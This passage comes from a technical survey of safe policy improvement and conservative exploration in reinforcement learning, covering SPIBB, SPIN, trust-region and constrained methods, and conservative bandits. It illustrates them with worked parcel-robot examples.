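S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible value. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the gain that the model predicts. The first term is small only when N is very large. For a task with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, N has to reach about 8.2 million before that term falls to a tenth of V_max at 95% confidence. The theorem shows that the rule gets safer with more data, but few operators could use it to certify a policy. Experiments provide better evidence for SPIBB. Simão and colleagues cite a benchmark on randomly generated tasks in which SPIBB and its softer variant were the most reliable methods.

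That variant comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019). It gives each state a budget for changes, rather than forbidding any change where data are scarce. Changing an action's probability uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action. If the uncertainty is 0.05 for the slow route and 0.30 for the fast one, moving a share p of trips from slow to fast uses 0.35p, so a budget of 0.07 allows the robot to move 20% of its trips. In experiments, the soft version found better policies than SPIBB, and more safely, but its guarantee is also loose. Even in the most favourable case, a budget of 0.07 at γ = 0.9 permits a loss of 0.7 V_max.

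SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown when the records come from human decisions. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action occurs in each state. They prove that using these estimates adds to the possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of episodes.

The choice between SPIBB and importance sampling depends mainly on the task. The variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the length of an episode, while SPIBB's error allowance grows only linearly. But SPIBB's guarantee covers only tasks with finitely many states, a restriction importance sampling doesn't have. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends safe policy improvement to learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of actions. Its bound guarantees an improvement only if the model's errors in predicting rewards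 and transitions are small enough.

### Testing against a forecast

All of these guarantees assume that the new policy will face the same environment that produced the records. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. Suppose a candidate's estimated success rate over the past four months was 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78, while the baseline stayed at 0.80. The candidate's average is higher, at 0.84, but if its success rate keeps falling at the same rate, it will be only 0.74 next month.

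Chandak and colleagues designed SPIN, the algorithm for smoothly drifting environments, to catch this. It first splits the past episodes into one part for finding a candidate and another for testing it. For each past episode, it uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned under the conditions at the time. SPIN then fits a curve made of sine and cosine waves to these estimates over time and extends it to make a forecast. An ordinary test that assumes no drift amounts to fitting a flat line.

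SPIN then estimates how wrong the forecast could be. Because there is only one real history, it uses the wild bootstrap to make artificial ones. It measures the gap between each past estimate and the fitted curve, keeps or reverses the sign of each gap with equal probability, and adds the results back to the curve. It then fits a new curve to this artificial history and makes a new forecast. After many repetitions, the spread of the forecasts, adjusted for the estimated noise in each artificial history, gives an interval for the true future value. Each gap stays with its episode and keeps its size, so an episode with a very noisy estimate stays noisy in every artificial history, which would not be true if the gaps were shuffled between episodes.

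The search picks the candidate with the highest lower bound, so it is pessimistic about the future just as offline training is about rarely tried actions. SPIN then uses the test data to compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline. Each bound may fail 2.5% of the time, for a total error rate of 5%. If the candidate's lower bound is higher than the baseline's upper bound, SPIN switches to the candidate; otherwise it keeps the baseline. It then collects another batch of episodes and starts again.

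Petrik and colleagues criticised this kind of comparison. If a bad season would hurt both policies equally, both intervals become wide and SPIN may reject a candidate that is better in every season. Such a rejection means worse performance but no loss of safety.

### Why slow drift caused more failures

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rose and fell with the seasons. The baseline was close to optimal at the start. They compared SPIN with a similar test that assumed no drift, and with an algorithm that forecast performance but deployed its candidates without a safety test. The target was for at most 5% of deployments to be worse than the baseline. The table gives the percentage that were worse, with the average improvement over the baseline in brackets.

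| Drift speed | Test assuming no drift | SPIN | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no drift) | 0.0% (0.85) | 0.0% (0.62) | 9.4% (0.73) |
| 1 | 19.8% (0.12) | 4.7% (0.28) | 37.6% (0.22) |
| 2 | 15.3% (0.07) | 6.4% (0.21) | 40.2% (0.16) |
| 3 | 11.9% (0.07) | 6.6% (0.18) | 38.6% (0.19) |

The test that assumed no drift failed most often at the slowest drift. At higher speeds, rewards swing more widely, so the estimates of past performance become noisier and the test's intervals widen. Few candidates pass, and the system mostly keeps the baseline. Under slow drift, the intervals stay narrow but are centered on the wrong value. In the four-month example, an estimate of 0.84 with a margin of 0.02 on either side would pass against a baseline of 0.80. With a margin of 0.10 it would fail, and the robot would avoid next month's drop to 0.74. So the test became safer at high speeds only because its estimates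 were too uncertain for most candidates to pass. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more deceptive than fast change, contrary to the common view that slow change is safe to ignore.

SPIN did far better, but it missed the 5% target at speeds 2 and 3. When it used three quarters of the data for the search and one quarter for the test, its failure rates fell to 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%, and its improvements to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14. A smaller test set makes the test harder to pass. SPIN's flexibility also reduces its improvement when nothing changes. At speed 0 it gained 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the simpler test, and neither had any failures.

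In a second experiment, on simulated diabetes patients whose sensitivity to insulin varied, both tests improved on the doctor's initial dose by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target. The simpler test sometimes deployed better policies than SPIN, but it also deployed bad ones that cancelled out the benefit. The patients' performance trends did not exactly fit SPIN's assumptions, so the result is some evidence that SPIN can work when those assumptions hold only roughly.

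SPIN's intervals reach their stated accuracy only as the number of past episodes grows without limit. SPIN also reuses test data to save episodes, as Thomas and colleagues' experiments do, so its successive tests are not fully independent. Importance sampling makes its estimates very noisy in long episodes, and Chandak and colleagues suggest using better forms of it as a remedy. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) addresses the same problem of estimating and improving a policy's future value, and reports better results than earlier methods on synthetic and real-world data.

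SPIN fails when conditions change abruptly. If a contractor closes a gate overnight, the fitted curve passes smoothly through the jump and the forecast can be badly wrong. An operator who detects the change can discard the older episodes, but then has few left to test with. Even under smooth drift, the waves in the curve have to capture a pattern that holds over the whole history, such as a yearly cycle. Chandak and colleagues advise checking how well the curve fits before relying on it.

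### When the new policy changes the environment

SPIN also assumes that the drift is the same whichever policy is deployed. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail, using a robot that does one job a day by walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return for both. Suppose each run lowers all later returns by 1%. Running still earns 25% more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will always choose to run. By day 24, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day. By day 48, its total is lower than that of a robot that has always walked.

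Old records don't show this problem if the robot mostly walked while collecting them. The motors barely wore, so the estimated returns from running hardly decline. A forecast based on that trend would be far too high, because returns fall faster once the robot starts running every day.

The paper's method, OPEN, corrects for this by using importance sampling twice. One set of weights estimates how well the new policy would have performed in an episode, as in SPIN. The other set applies to the previous episode and gives more weight to cases where the old policy acted as the new one would, since these show how the environment changes when the new policy is used. OPEN then learns a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one's, and applies it repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

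Noise in today's estimated performance makes such a rule hard to learn, because it causes a standard regression to underestimate how strongly today's performance predicts tomorrow's. When the noise is as large as the real signal, the estimated relationship is half its true strength, however much data the operator has. OPEN therefore predicts today's performance from yesterday's estimate and uses this prediction in place of today's noisy estimate. This works because yesterday's estimate is related to today's true performance but not to today's noise.

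Chandak, Shankar and colleagues tested OPEN on the walking robot, a car whose engine weakened with hard driving, a diabetes simulator and the dispatch of air ambulances. Its forecasts were generally less biased than those of methods that ignored change or attributed it entirely to outside causes. But at high rates of change, the double weighting sometimes made OPEN's forecasts very noisy. OPEN also requires the way performance changes to stay fixed. It can forecast that a new policy would wear out the motors, but it doesn't bound the chance that the forecast is wrong.

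*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does keep a guarantee. The paper considers a car among pedestrians who react to how it drives. The car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans to stay outside a margin around it. Data collected during slow driving show how large the margin must be only for slow driving. If the margin is made smaller, the car plans more boldly, pedestrians may respond differently, and the margin may then be too small.

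Their solution starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and shrinks it in steps. After each batch of runs, they measure the margin q that would have covered the pedestrians' actual paths in the required share of runs. They then add an allowance for how much the pedestrians could change their behaviour in response to the new plan. If a change of 1 in the margin can shift that behaviour by at most κ, the new margin has to satisfy

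new margin = q + κ(old margin − new margin)

which gives a new margin of (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ). In a test with six small drones, the old margin was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the first update reduced the margin to 3.82 metres. By the fifth it was about 1 metre.

In the experiment with a car and a pedestrian, the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs. The full method met this target throughout. Without the allowance, the share fell to nearly zero in the early episodes, even though the method recalibrated on fresh data each time, and it recovered only once the margin had stabilised. In the drone test, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear. That test therefore shows a gain in efficiency but gives little evidence about safety.

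The guarantee requires a safe starting margin and a limit on how strongly others can react. If a developer estimates that limit from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. The proof that the margin converges also requires κ to be below 1/3. The drone test used 0.6, so the proof does not cover the convergence seen there. The allowance also does not cover changes unrelated to the policy. If pedestrians become less careful for reasons that have nothing to do with the car, a margin based on earlier runs may be too small, even if the car's plan stays the same.

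## Does keeping each update small keep it safe?

An operator can change a policy in small steps and collect fresh data after each one. Several theorems bound how much worse one small step can make the policy if the environment stays the same. For long tasks, these bounds are usually too loose to show that a step is safe, and many small steps can add up to a large change.

### Why a large change makes old data misleading

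A new policy may take the robot to states that the old one rarely visited, where the operator has little data. Suppose the parcel robot comes to a fork. The old policy takes the road on 99% of trips and goes through a yard on the other 1%. 80% of parcels arrive on time by road and 90% through the yard, so the overall rate is 80.1%. The new policy always goes through the yard but drives too fast there, which lowers the yard's on-time rate to 40%.

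The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in the same state, if the old policy takes over again afterwards. Turning into the yard has an advantage of 0.099 (0.90 − 0.801). Speeding in the yard has an advantage of −0.5, but the old policy is there on only 1% of trips. If the operator weights each advantage by the old policy's visits, the speeding hardly counts:

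predicted change = 0.099 − 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.094

The new policy is in the yard on every trip, so the true change is 0.099 − 0.5, or −0.401.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove that weighting by the new policy's visits always gives the exact answer:

J(new) − J(old) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × average advantage of the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits

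J is the expected return, and later visits are discounted just as later rewards are. The operator has no record of the new policy's visits before deploying it, so practical methods use the old policy's visits and try to bound the resulting error, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calls the remainder. At the fork, the remainder is −0.495, about five times the size of the predicted gain.

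### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, follows the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. At the fork, this changes the success rate by

0.094α − 0.495α²

The second term contains α² because most of the damage occurs only if the robot departs from the old policy twice, first by turning into the yard and then by speeding. This rarely happens when α is small. The mixture beats the old policy as long as α is below 0.19. It does best at about 0.095, where it gains a little under half a percentage point.

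For any task, the change is bounded by

J(mixture) − J(old) ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × (A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

A is the new policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any single state. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ, the mixture has not used the new policy before step t, so the robot is wherever the old policy would have taken it, and the old data apply. Otherwise the robot could be anywhere, and an action from the new policy could be worth up to 2ε less than estimated from the data. Adding up these possible losses over all steps, with discounting, gives the second term.

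If the average advantage A of the new policy's actions is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, γ is 0.99, and A is 10, which is very large for a single action. Kakade and Langford's rule then sets α to 0.00025, so the new policy chooses about one action in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is at least 0.125.

Kakade and Langford's algorithm also needs to start episodes in a wide range of states, so that it learns about places the old policy rarely reaches. A developer can start a simulated robot anywhere, but few operators could do this with a working one. The guaranteed improvement is an average over those starting states, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't in general improve both this average and the return from the robot's usual starting point.

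### Trust regions

Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks, because each update adds another policy to the mix. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to any two policies that choose their actions at random. They replace α with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others, in the state where this share is largest:

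J(new) ≥ predicted J(new) − 4γεα² / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The proof links the two policies' random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α, and then applies the argument for mixtures. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, moving 7% of the probability could lower the return by 19 out of 100.

The algorithm, TRPO, measures the change in a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over actions of

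old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

A divergence of 0.01 lets an action's probability rise from 50% to about 57%. Schulman and colleagues first turn their bound into a penalty on this divergence, but find that the penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO instead limits the divergence to a chosen step size δ. This limit applies to the average divergence over the states the old policy visits, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. TRPO usually improves the policy at each step but no longer guarantees improvement. It trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk.

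Averaging leaves rarely visited states almost unprotected. In a state that makes up 1% of visits, the new policy can go from choosing between two actions at random to choosing the same one 95% of the time. This adds only 0.0083 to the average divergence, so a step size of 0.01 allows it. The yard is such a state, and an update could take the policy from driving fast there half the time to doing so 95% of the time.

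### Adding a cost limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add a cost limit d to the trust region. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ (CPO swaps the old and new probabilities in TRPO's formula). Both predictions use the current policy's visits, so the true cost can be higher than predicted. Achiam and colleagues prove that

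true cost ≤ predicted cost + (2γε_C / (1 − γ)²) × average total variation distance

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The average distance is again over the states that the current policy visits. This gives some theoretical support to TRPO's use of an average, which had been a rule of thumb.

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, implies that the average distance is at most √(δ/2). Since the predicted cost is at most d, the bound becomes

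excess cost ≤ √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, this is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore permits the worst possible policy, even with a cost limit of 0.

The bound is more useful for short tasks. At γ = 0.9, the same step allows an excess of 1.3 out of a maximum of 10. Developers can also use the bound to see what makes an update risky. Cutting the step size to a quarter at least halves the possible excess, whereas raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 110. If ε_C stayed at 0.1, reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a step size of about 0.0000005. In practice, ε_C tends to shrink with the step because a policy has no advantage over itself, so the step might not need to be quite so small.

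CPO did far better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle, and to collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training. Another method, which raised or lowered a penalty depending on the latest cost, often overshot the limit or was too cautious. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, while with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

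Computing the exact update is too slow for a large neural network, so CPO approximates it and sometimes breaks the limit. When no permitted step would bring the policy back within the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety buffer by counting the estimated chance of soon entering an unsafe state as an extra cost. The buffer made up for almost all the approximation error. But the tests used simulated robots, which could break the limit without hurting anyone, and their environment never changed.

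### When the value estimates are wrong

The theory behind these cautious updates also assumes accurate values for nearly every action in every state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural networks can't meet this requirement, so the guarantees that TRPO and similar algorithms inherit from conservative policy iteration often fail. If a network wrongly gives speeding in the yard a positive advantage, even a small update can move the policy in the wrong direction.

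Their own algorithm accepts only pessimistic value estimates. For every state and action, the estimate must satisfy

estimate ≤ reward + γ × average estimate for the next state and action under the current policy

Applying this inequality to each later estimate in turn gradually replaces the estimates with real rewards, so an estimate that satisfies it everywhere can't be higher than the true value. Each new estimate must also be at least as high as the last, so the lower bound on the policy's return never falls, even if an update lowers the actual return.

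Checking the inequality everywhere requires a model of the environment. In tests on simulated robots, the algorithm had only samples of experience, and its estimates were often, but not always, below the measured returns. The theory also assumes that the environment stays the same, so the floor has the same weakness as the certificates from pessimistic training.

### How small steps add up

A step size of 0.01 moves at most 7.1% of the probability on average, so it takes at least fifteen steps to turn a policy into a completely different one. For a choice between two routes, fifteen steps can raise the fast route's share of trips from about 6% to 94%. If the operator measures the cost again after each step, CPO's bound on excess cost applies to each step separately and doesn't grow with the number of steps. The possible loss of reward does accumulate, because each update may lower the return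 a little and the next update starts from that lower return.

A single small update can be dangerous in a critical state. Suppose the robot passes a loading dock 100 times a day, with a 0.1% chance each time of turning towards the edge. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 can raise that chance to 0.8%, which raises the chance of at least one such turn in a day from about 10% to 55%. The KL divergence depends only on the action probabilities, so it is the same whether the wrong turn scratches a parcel or destroys the robot. ε_C reflects the harm, but an operator rarely knows its value in the worst state.

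### Measuring from a fixed reference

An operator can instead limit how far the policy moves from a fixed reference policy that is known to be safe, as developers of language models often do with a divergence penalty. The total change then stays within the limit, however many updates follow. For example, if the reference policy takes the fast route on 10% of trips, and no action may become more than three times as likely as under that policy, the robot can take the fast route on at most 30% of trips.

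*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets this multiple, β, according to how much harm the user will accept. The method reweights the reference policy's records to estimate the harm at each value of β. It starts with a very small β, which nearly reproduces the reference policy, and raises it only as long as every value so far has met the limit, with an allowance for sampling error. This keeps the expected harm within the user's limit, even with finite data, whereas picking the largest β that looks safe would favour values whose harm the data happen to underestimate.

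In a test on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on harm led to better designs because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made. Prinster and colleagues' argument for reusing the old records assumes that the environment is stationary. The basic form of the problem also treats each situation as independent of the previous action, so it leaves out the change in which states the system visits, which caused the trouble at the fork.

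A fixed reference also restricts useful changes. When building work lowers the slow route's success rate to 0.55 and the fast route's is 0.85, switching entirely to the fast route would raise the overall success rate by 0.27 over the reference policy, but capping the fast route at 30% of trips limits the gain to 0.06. If the new environment has made the reference policy unsafe, staying close to it offers little protection.

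A limit on distance from a fixed policy can't simply replace the limit on distance from the last policy. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) argues that limiting only the distance from some other policy can break the guarantee of steady improvement, because the data come from the last policy. Its method uses two trust regions, one around the last policy and one around a second policy. An operator could similarly use two limits, one around the last policy to keep the predictions accurate and one around a fixed policy to cap the total change.

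*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that mixes a fixed, safe baseline policy with one that explores. It chooses the mix so that, with high probability, the expected reward stays above a threshold in every episode.

### Widening the margin as the policy changes

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can widen the safety margin according to how much each update changes the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that rely on an imperfect model of how a robot moves. The controller keeps the robot safe if the model's error never exceeds a margin r during a run. But changing r changes how the robot moves and therefore the error, just as the car's margin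 changed how pedestrians behaved.

In one of their examples, a machine must keep its position above 0, but its model reverses the effect of the controls. While the operator collects data, a fixed policy happens to move the machine away from 0, so every run is safe. The operator measures the large model error and sets a margin to match. The new controller is then designed to push the machine harder away from 0, but because the model is backwards, it drives the machine past 0 and makes every run unsafe.

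To prevent this, the new margin has to satisfy

new margin ≥ q + β_T × largest change in the controller's output in any state

where q is the margin that would have covered the model's error in the required share of recent runs, and β_T limits how much a change in the controller can increase the error. The same group's method for a car among pedestrians used a similar allowance while shrinking a margin. The 2026 paper also covers a margin that has turned out too small. If a change of 1 in the margin can shift the error by at most κ, and κ is below 1, the margin becomes

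(q − κ × old margin) / (1 − κ)

If the old margin is 2, q is 2.2 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 2.29. It has to exceed q because widening the margin changes the controller again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. With their method, the margin covered the model's error in 99.8% of runs, above the target of at least 90%. Coverage fell to 87.2% when they recalibrated after each update without the allowance, and to 66.8% when they calibrated only once. The experiment shows that the allowance keeps the margin valid, but it doesn't show that the allowance prevents accidents in practice, because all three methods avoided every collision.

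β_T grows exponentially with the length of a run, which can make the margin far too cautious for long tasks. The developer can estimate it from data instead, at the price of some confidence in the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to groups of robots that share the calculation. It also points out that some related methods guarantee only that the margin is wrong no more than a set share of the time in the long run, or that repeated updates eventually settle down. Neither guarantee covers the next update.

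### The error that no step size removes

The method for conformal controllers allows the robot's dynamics to be unknown, but they have to stay the same. The bounds for conservative policy iteration, TRPO and CPO also compare two policies in one environment. If the environment has changed as well, the total change in return has two parts:

J_new env(new policy) − J_old env(old policy) = [J_new env(new policy) − J_new env(old policy)] + [J_new env(old policy) − J_old env(old policy)]

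A small step limits only the first part. The second part doesn't involve the new policy, so it stays the same even if the operator makes no update. For the parcel robot on the slow route, that part is 0.55 − 0.80, a loss of 0.25. Smaller steps also delay recovery. A robot that starts with 6% of its trips on the fast route needs about fifteen updates of size 0.01 to reach 94%, and each update needs fresh data. Meanwhile, the robot keeps losing parcels on the slow route.

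*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an exact formula for the second part. At each state the policy visits, the formula multiplies the change in the probability of each next state by the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted value of that next state. So a change matters only at states the policy visits, and only if it makes better or worse next states more likely. The operator needs to know both sets of transition probabilities to use the formula.

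Other recent bounds have similar problems. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) accounts for a change of policy and a change of dynamics together. Its bound uses the constant 2r_max / (1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward, so, like the earlier bound for a fixed policy, it becomes very loose in long tasks. *DADiff* (2026) bounds the difference by the distance between a generative model's trajectories for the two environments, instead of comparing the transition probabilities directly. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Kakade and Langford's formula to an environment that changes over time, but both policies must still face the same sequence of changes.

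A developer who can list the likely changes in advance can account for them in every update. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that guards against the worst environment in an uncertainty set. At each training update, the algorithm has guarantees on both the improvement in worst-case reward and the violation of the cost limit.

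Cost limits become harder to enforce in this setting. A common approach turns the limit into a penalty and searches for the right weight, which works in a single known environment under mild conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state example to prove that the penalized problem may not be equivalent to the original one when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Methods that tune a penalty may then miss the best policy that meets the limit, although the proof doesn't show that they always will. The paper's algorithm works with the limits directly. In a grid world and a hill-climbing car task, it performed well and met the limits in the worst case, while the version without an uncertainty set could fail to meet them. As with any uncertainty set, a change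 that the developer didn't foresee could still break the cost limit, however small the updates.

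## Can a system explore without falling far below its baseline?

Small updates make a policy change slowly, but the robot still has to take the fast route to find out how good it is, and some of those trips may fail. Conservative exploration limits the total loss from these trials by letting the system try new actions only while its total performance stays above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have achieved.

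### A budget for trials

The idea comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and its choices don't affect later rounds. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. After every round t, they require

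total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline's reward per round

with α = 0.1 for this company. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget.

Suppose the parcel robot's baseline is the slow route, which delivers 80% of parcels on time, and α is again 0.1. The requirement grows by 0.72 per trip, so each slow trip adds 0.08 to the budget. A trip by a completely unknown route might deliver no parcels on time and reduce the budget by 0.72, so the robot needs nine slow trips to make up for one such trial. The fast route has a floor of 0.60, so a trip there reduces the budget by at most 0.12, and two slow trips make up for it with 0.04 left over. In the long run, the robot could make 10% of its trips by an unknown route, or 40% by the fast one. The floors that pessimistic training produces therefore allow more exploration later.

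The simplest strategy is to save the whole budget first and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, saving first multiplies regret by roughly 1 / (α × baseline reward), or 12.5 for the robot. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between using the baseline to build up a margin above the requirement and using that margin to explore. In each round, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the value of every action and proposes the action with the highest upper bound. It then adds up the lower bounds for all the actions taken so far, including the proposed one. If the total meets the requirement, it takes the proposed action, and otherwise it uses the baseline. The algorithm thus uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try and pessimistic ones to check whether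 trying it is safe. It also recomputes the lower bounds in every round, so good results on the fast route raise the value it assigns to earlier fast trips. Once that route's lower bound passes 0.72, further trips there no longer reduce the margin. With a simple 95% bound, this takes about 47 fast trips if 90% of them are on time, and somewhat more if the bound has to hold after every trip. With this algorithm, the constraint adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such an addition.

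In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues let the baseline's reward vary between rounds, as it does when a website shows advertisements to different visitors. They compare the system with what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds, and prove that the number of rounds spent on the baseline stays under a limit that doesn't grow with the running time. The limit can still be very large. For two routes worth 0.80 and 0.90, at 95% confidence, their formula allows more than 80,000 baseline trips.

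### Choosing a constraint for sequential tasks

In a bandit, going back to the baseline always rebuilds the budget, but in a sequential task an experiment can leave the system in a bad state. If an experiment leaves the robot on the far side of the site with a nearly empty battery, the baseline has to continue from there and may collect less reward than usual. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore begins with the question of what the constraint should be.

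No algorithm, even one that knows the best policy, can guarantee that a system's actual rewards will never total less than 90% of what the baseline would have received. Suppose the best policy delivers 90% of parcels on time and the baseline 80%, with independent outcomes. On the first trip, there is an 8% chance (0.10 × 0.80) that the best policy's parcel is late when the baseline's would have been on time, which already breaks the constraint. An allowance for bad luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains actual rewards, but assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant, so a system can build up actual reward before each trial.

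Garcelon and colleagues also consider comparing the long-run average reward of each policy, but a policy with a high long-run average may earn little in the short time the system uses it. Another option is to average over all the runs the learning algorithm might have produced. However, the operator sees only one run, and simulating the others in an estimated model introduces an error that grows over time.

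Their solution is to treat the sequence of policies that the algorithm happened to choose as fixed, and average only over the randomness of the environment:

expected total reward of the policies used so far ≥ (1 − α) × expected total reward of the baseline

This has to hold at every step, with high probability. An unlucky robot can still deliver fewer parcels than the constraint suggests.

The CUCRL2 algorithm constructs a set of environments that fit all the data so far, including the baseline's. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average in the most favourable of these environments, then evaluates that policy in the least favourable one. It adds the result to similar lower estimates for the earlier policies, and subtracts an allowance for each policy in case it started in a poor state. It runs the new policy if the total meets the requirement, and the baseline otherwise. No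 policy may run for more than one step longer than the previous one, so the algorithm can calculate in advance how much reward a bad policy might lose.

Regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the constraint. A run 100 times as long has about 10 times the total regret, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth. But the time spent on the baseline can also grow with the square root of the number of steps. If the task has fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

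Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom with space for six items, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint in 100 runs. The unconstrained algorithm often broke it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when α was small. To meet the constraint, CUCRL2 had to follow the baseline at first, and for longer when α was smaller. In these tests, it also re-evaluated earlier policies with the latest data, a useful refinement that the regret proof doesn't cover.

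CUCRL2 needs a model of the environment, which is hard to build when there are too many states to list. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, instead use importance sampling to compare the new policy with the average of all the policies used so far. It is therefore enough for one earlier policy to have tried an action reasonably often. They subtract a margin for error from each estimate and run the new policy only if the total of these low estimates meets the requirement. If the baseline's value is also uncertain, they use a high estimate for it. The constraint adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. This result requires every policy the algorithm might choose to overlap sufficiently with the earlier ones, which is harder to ensure in long episodes.

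### Protecting every episode

A cumulative budget allows the robot to make nine good trips and then a terrible one. StepMix, the algorithm by Li and colleagues that mixes a baseline with an exploring policy, applies its minimum return to every episode, so good trips can't make up for a later bad one. It builds policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to an optimistic policy. It finds the earliest switch for which the lower bound on the return still meets the minimum, and mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier. A simpler version, EpsMix, tosses a weighted coin before each episode and follows either the baseline or the optimistic policy throughout.

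With a minimum of 0.72 and floors of 0.80 and 0.60, the robot can take the fast route with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72. It can take an unknown route with probability 0.1. These shares are the same as under the cumulative budget, but the robot can no longer save up for a long series of trials.

Another weakness of the guarantee is that it averages over the coin toss, so nothing protects a parcel once the coin has selected the unknown route. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about EpsMix, and StepMix also makes a random choice, although only at one step. They motivate the stricter constraint with the example of a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk, but the constraint limits only an average, so it doesn't rule out damage on a particular attempt.

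Constraining every episode, rather than only the cumulative total, adds relatively little regret. Let κ be the distance from the baseline down to the allowed minimum, and Δ the distance from the baseline up to the best policy. The per-episode constraint adds a regret term proportional to Δ/κ², while the lower bound for a cumulative constraint is proportional to Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)). With κ = 0.08 and Δ = 0.10, and ignoring constants, the first term is 2.25 times the second. Neither term grows with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

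StepMix can also start without a known baseline, by training a pessimistic policy on old records and using that as the baseline. Half of the margin between the behaviour policy's value and the minimum then covers training errors, which leaves the other half for exploration. Halving the margin quadruples the number of records needed. In tests on a task with five states and three steps per episode, both algorithms reached the best policy from baselines trained on 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes, and did so sooner with the larger dataset.

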